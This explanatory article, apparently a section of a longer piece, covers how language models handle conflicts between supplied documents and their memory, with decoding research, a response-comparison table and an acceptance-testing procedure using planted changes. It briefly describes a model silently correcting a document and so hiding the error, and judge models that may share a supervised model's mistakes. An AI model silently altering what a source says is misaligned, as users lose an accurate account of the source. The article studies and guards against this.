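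Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that context-aware decoding caused large losses in accuracy on newer models. When Qwen2.5-7B was given correct passages from Natural Questions, the method lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 21.9%. The model often stopped too early, for example answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". Llama 3 8B instead kept copying the passage after giving the answer. The scoring required an exact match, so the accuracy figures understate how useful some of these answers were.

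The method needs two calculations for every word, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). It also needs the probabilities of possible next words, which Jiang and colleagues note are unavailable from services that return only finished text. Most users of commercial chat models therefore can't apply it themselves.

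### When the document is wrong

All these remedies are meant to make the model follow the document, but the document may contain a mistake. If a leaflet lists ten times the safe dose of a medicine, an assistant that repeats that dose without comment is dangerous.

Early experiments with swapped passages mostly measured whether models failed to follow the text. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, separately measured how often models followed memory when the text was right and how often they followed the text when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues went further by first testing what each model knew. They asked every question in three wordings and kept it only if the model got all three right or all three wrong.

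When four models using ordinary decoding knew the right answer but were given a passage that was wrong, they gave the right answer only 1.0% to 5.3% of the time. Given a passage that named Lyon as the capital of France, they answered Lyon. With context-aware decoding, they did slightly worse.

The researchers then developed a method that compares the model's confidence in its most likely next word with and without the text. If the model is more confident with the text, the method strengthens the text's influence. Otherwise, it shifts the answer towards what the model remembers. When the passage was wrong, this raised accuracy to between 15.8% and 33.3%. When the passage was right and the model had been wrong, accuracy rose for one model and fell by two to four points for the other three.

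However, confidence doesn't show whether the document is right. In the *Gatsby* example, the model gives "bonds" a probability of 0.90 without the text, while its most probable word with the text has only 0.60. The method would therefore move the answer further towards "bonds" and make the model recite. The model can't always tell a deliberate change from a printing error, and which answer is useful depends only on the user's purpose.

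A model can respond to such a conflict in three ways. Suppose again that the standard lease gives 30 days' notice and this one gives 3.

| Response | If the 3 is intentional | If the 3 is a typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience: "3 days" | Correct | Repeats the error without a warning |
| Silent correction: "30 days" | Misstates the lease | Gives the intended period but hides the error |
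| Flagged conflict: "The lease says 3 days, but the usual period is 30" | Correct, with a possibly useful warning | Reports the lease and reveals the error |

When a task must rest on a document, the worst choice is for the model to correct an error silently. Even if the correction is right, a lawyer still needs to know what the signed lease says. Repeating the document exactly suits a program that copies dates into a database, provided somebody checks the documents elsewhere. For most other work, the best default is for the model to give the document's answer and flag the suspected error. It can put the warning in a separate field so that a program can still read the answer.

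If a model flags too often, readers will ignore its warnings. Some warnings will also be wrong because the model's training data is out of date. For instance, a model trained on Thailand's old rules on Social Security payments might wrongly flag the current statute for including siblings.

Models also don't reliably report both sides of a contradiction. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two contradictory passages and expected both answers, it scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. Human readers are also more likely to miss a plausible contradiction.

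### An acceptance procedure

Before relying on a model for a grounded task, an organisation can test it with planted changes:

1. Decide how the model should handle a conflict. Usually it should report the document's version and may add a warning.
2. Collect documents like those it will handle in practice, and plant believable, consistent changes to facts that the model already knows.
3. Run the system on the altered and unaltered versions, with the same instructions, document lengths and tools that people will use.
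4. Have a person count the memory answers and flagged conflicts on the altered versions, and the ordinary mistakes and unnecessary warnings on the unaltered ones.
5. If a judge will supervise the work, give it the altered documents with both text answers and memory answers. Count how many of each it accepts.

The last step needs memory answers prepared in advance. If the supervised model recites in 5% of cases, 60 planted changes will produce only about three real recitations, which is too few to test the judge. Any real recitations are still worth adding, because the judge may be more likely to share another model's mistake than to accept one that a researcher wrote.

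The number of planted changes determines how much a clean result means. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 60 trials gives

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

With no failures in 60 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. One failure in 60 raises the upper limit to nearly 8%.

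Sixty changes in a single contract don't count as 60 independent trials, because a model that misreads one clause may misread others for the same reason. Suppose a tester plants ten changes in each of six contracts, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same contract. Applying the formula for correlated judges to each contract reduces the 60 trials to about 21 independent ones. With no failures, the true failure rate could then be as high as 13%. Planting one change in each of 60 contracts would be more informative but take longer to prepare.

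The acceptable rate depends on how many changes a typical document contains. If a model misses each change 5% of the time, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in about 19% of contracts with four changes. The organisation should repeat the test with new changes whenever it switches models or substantially rewrites the prompt.
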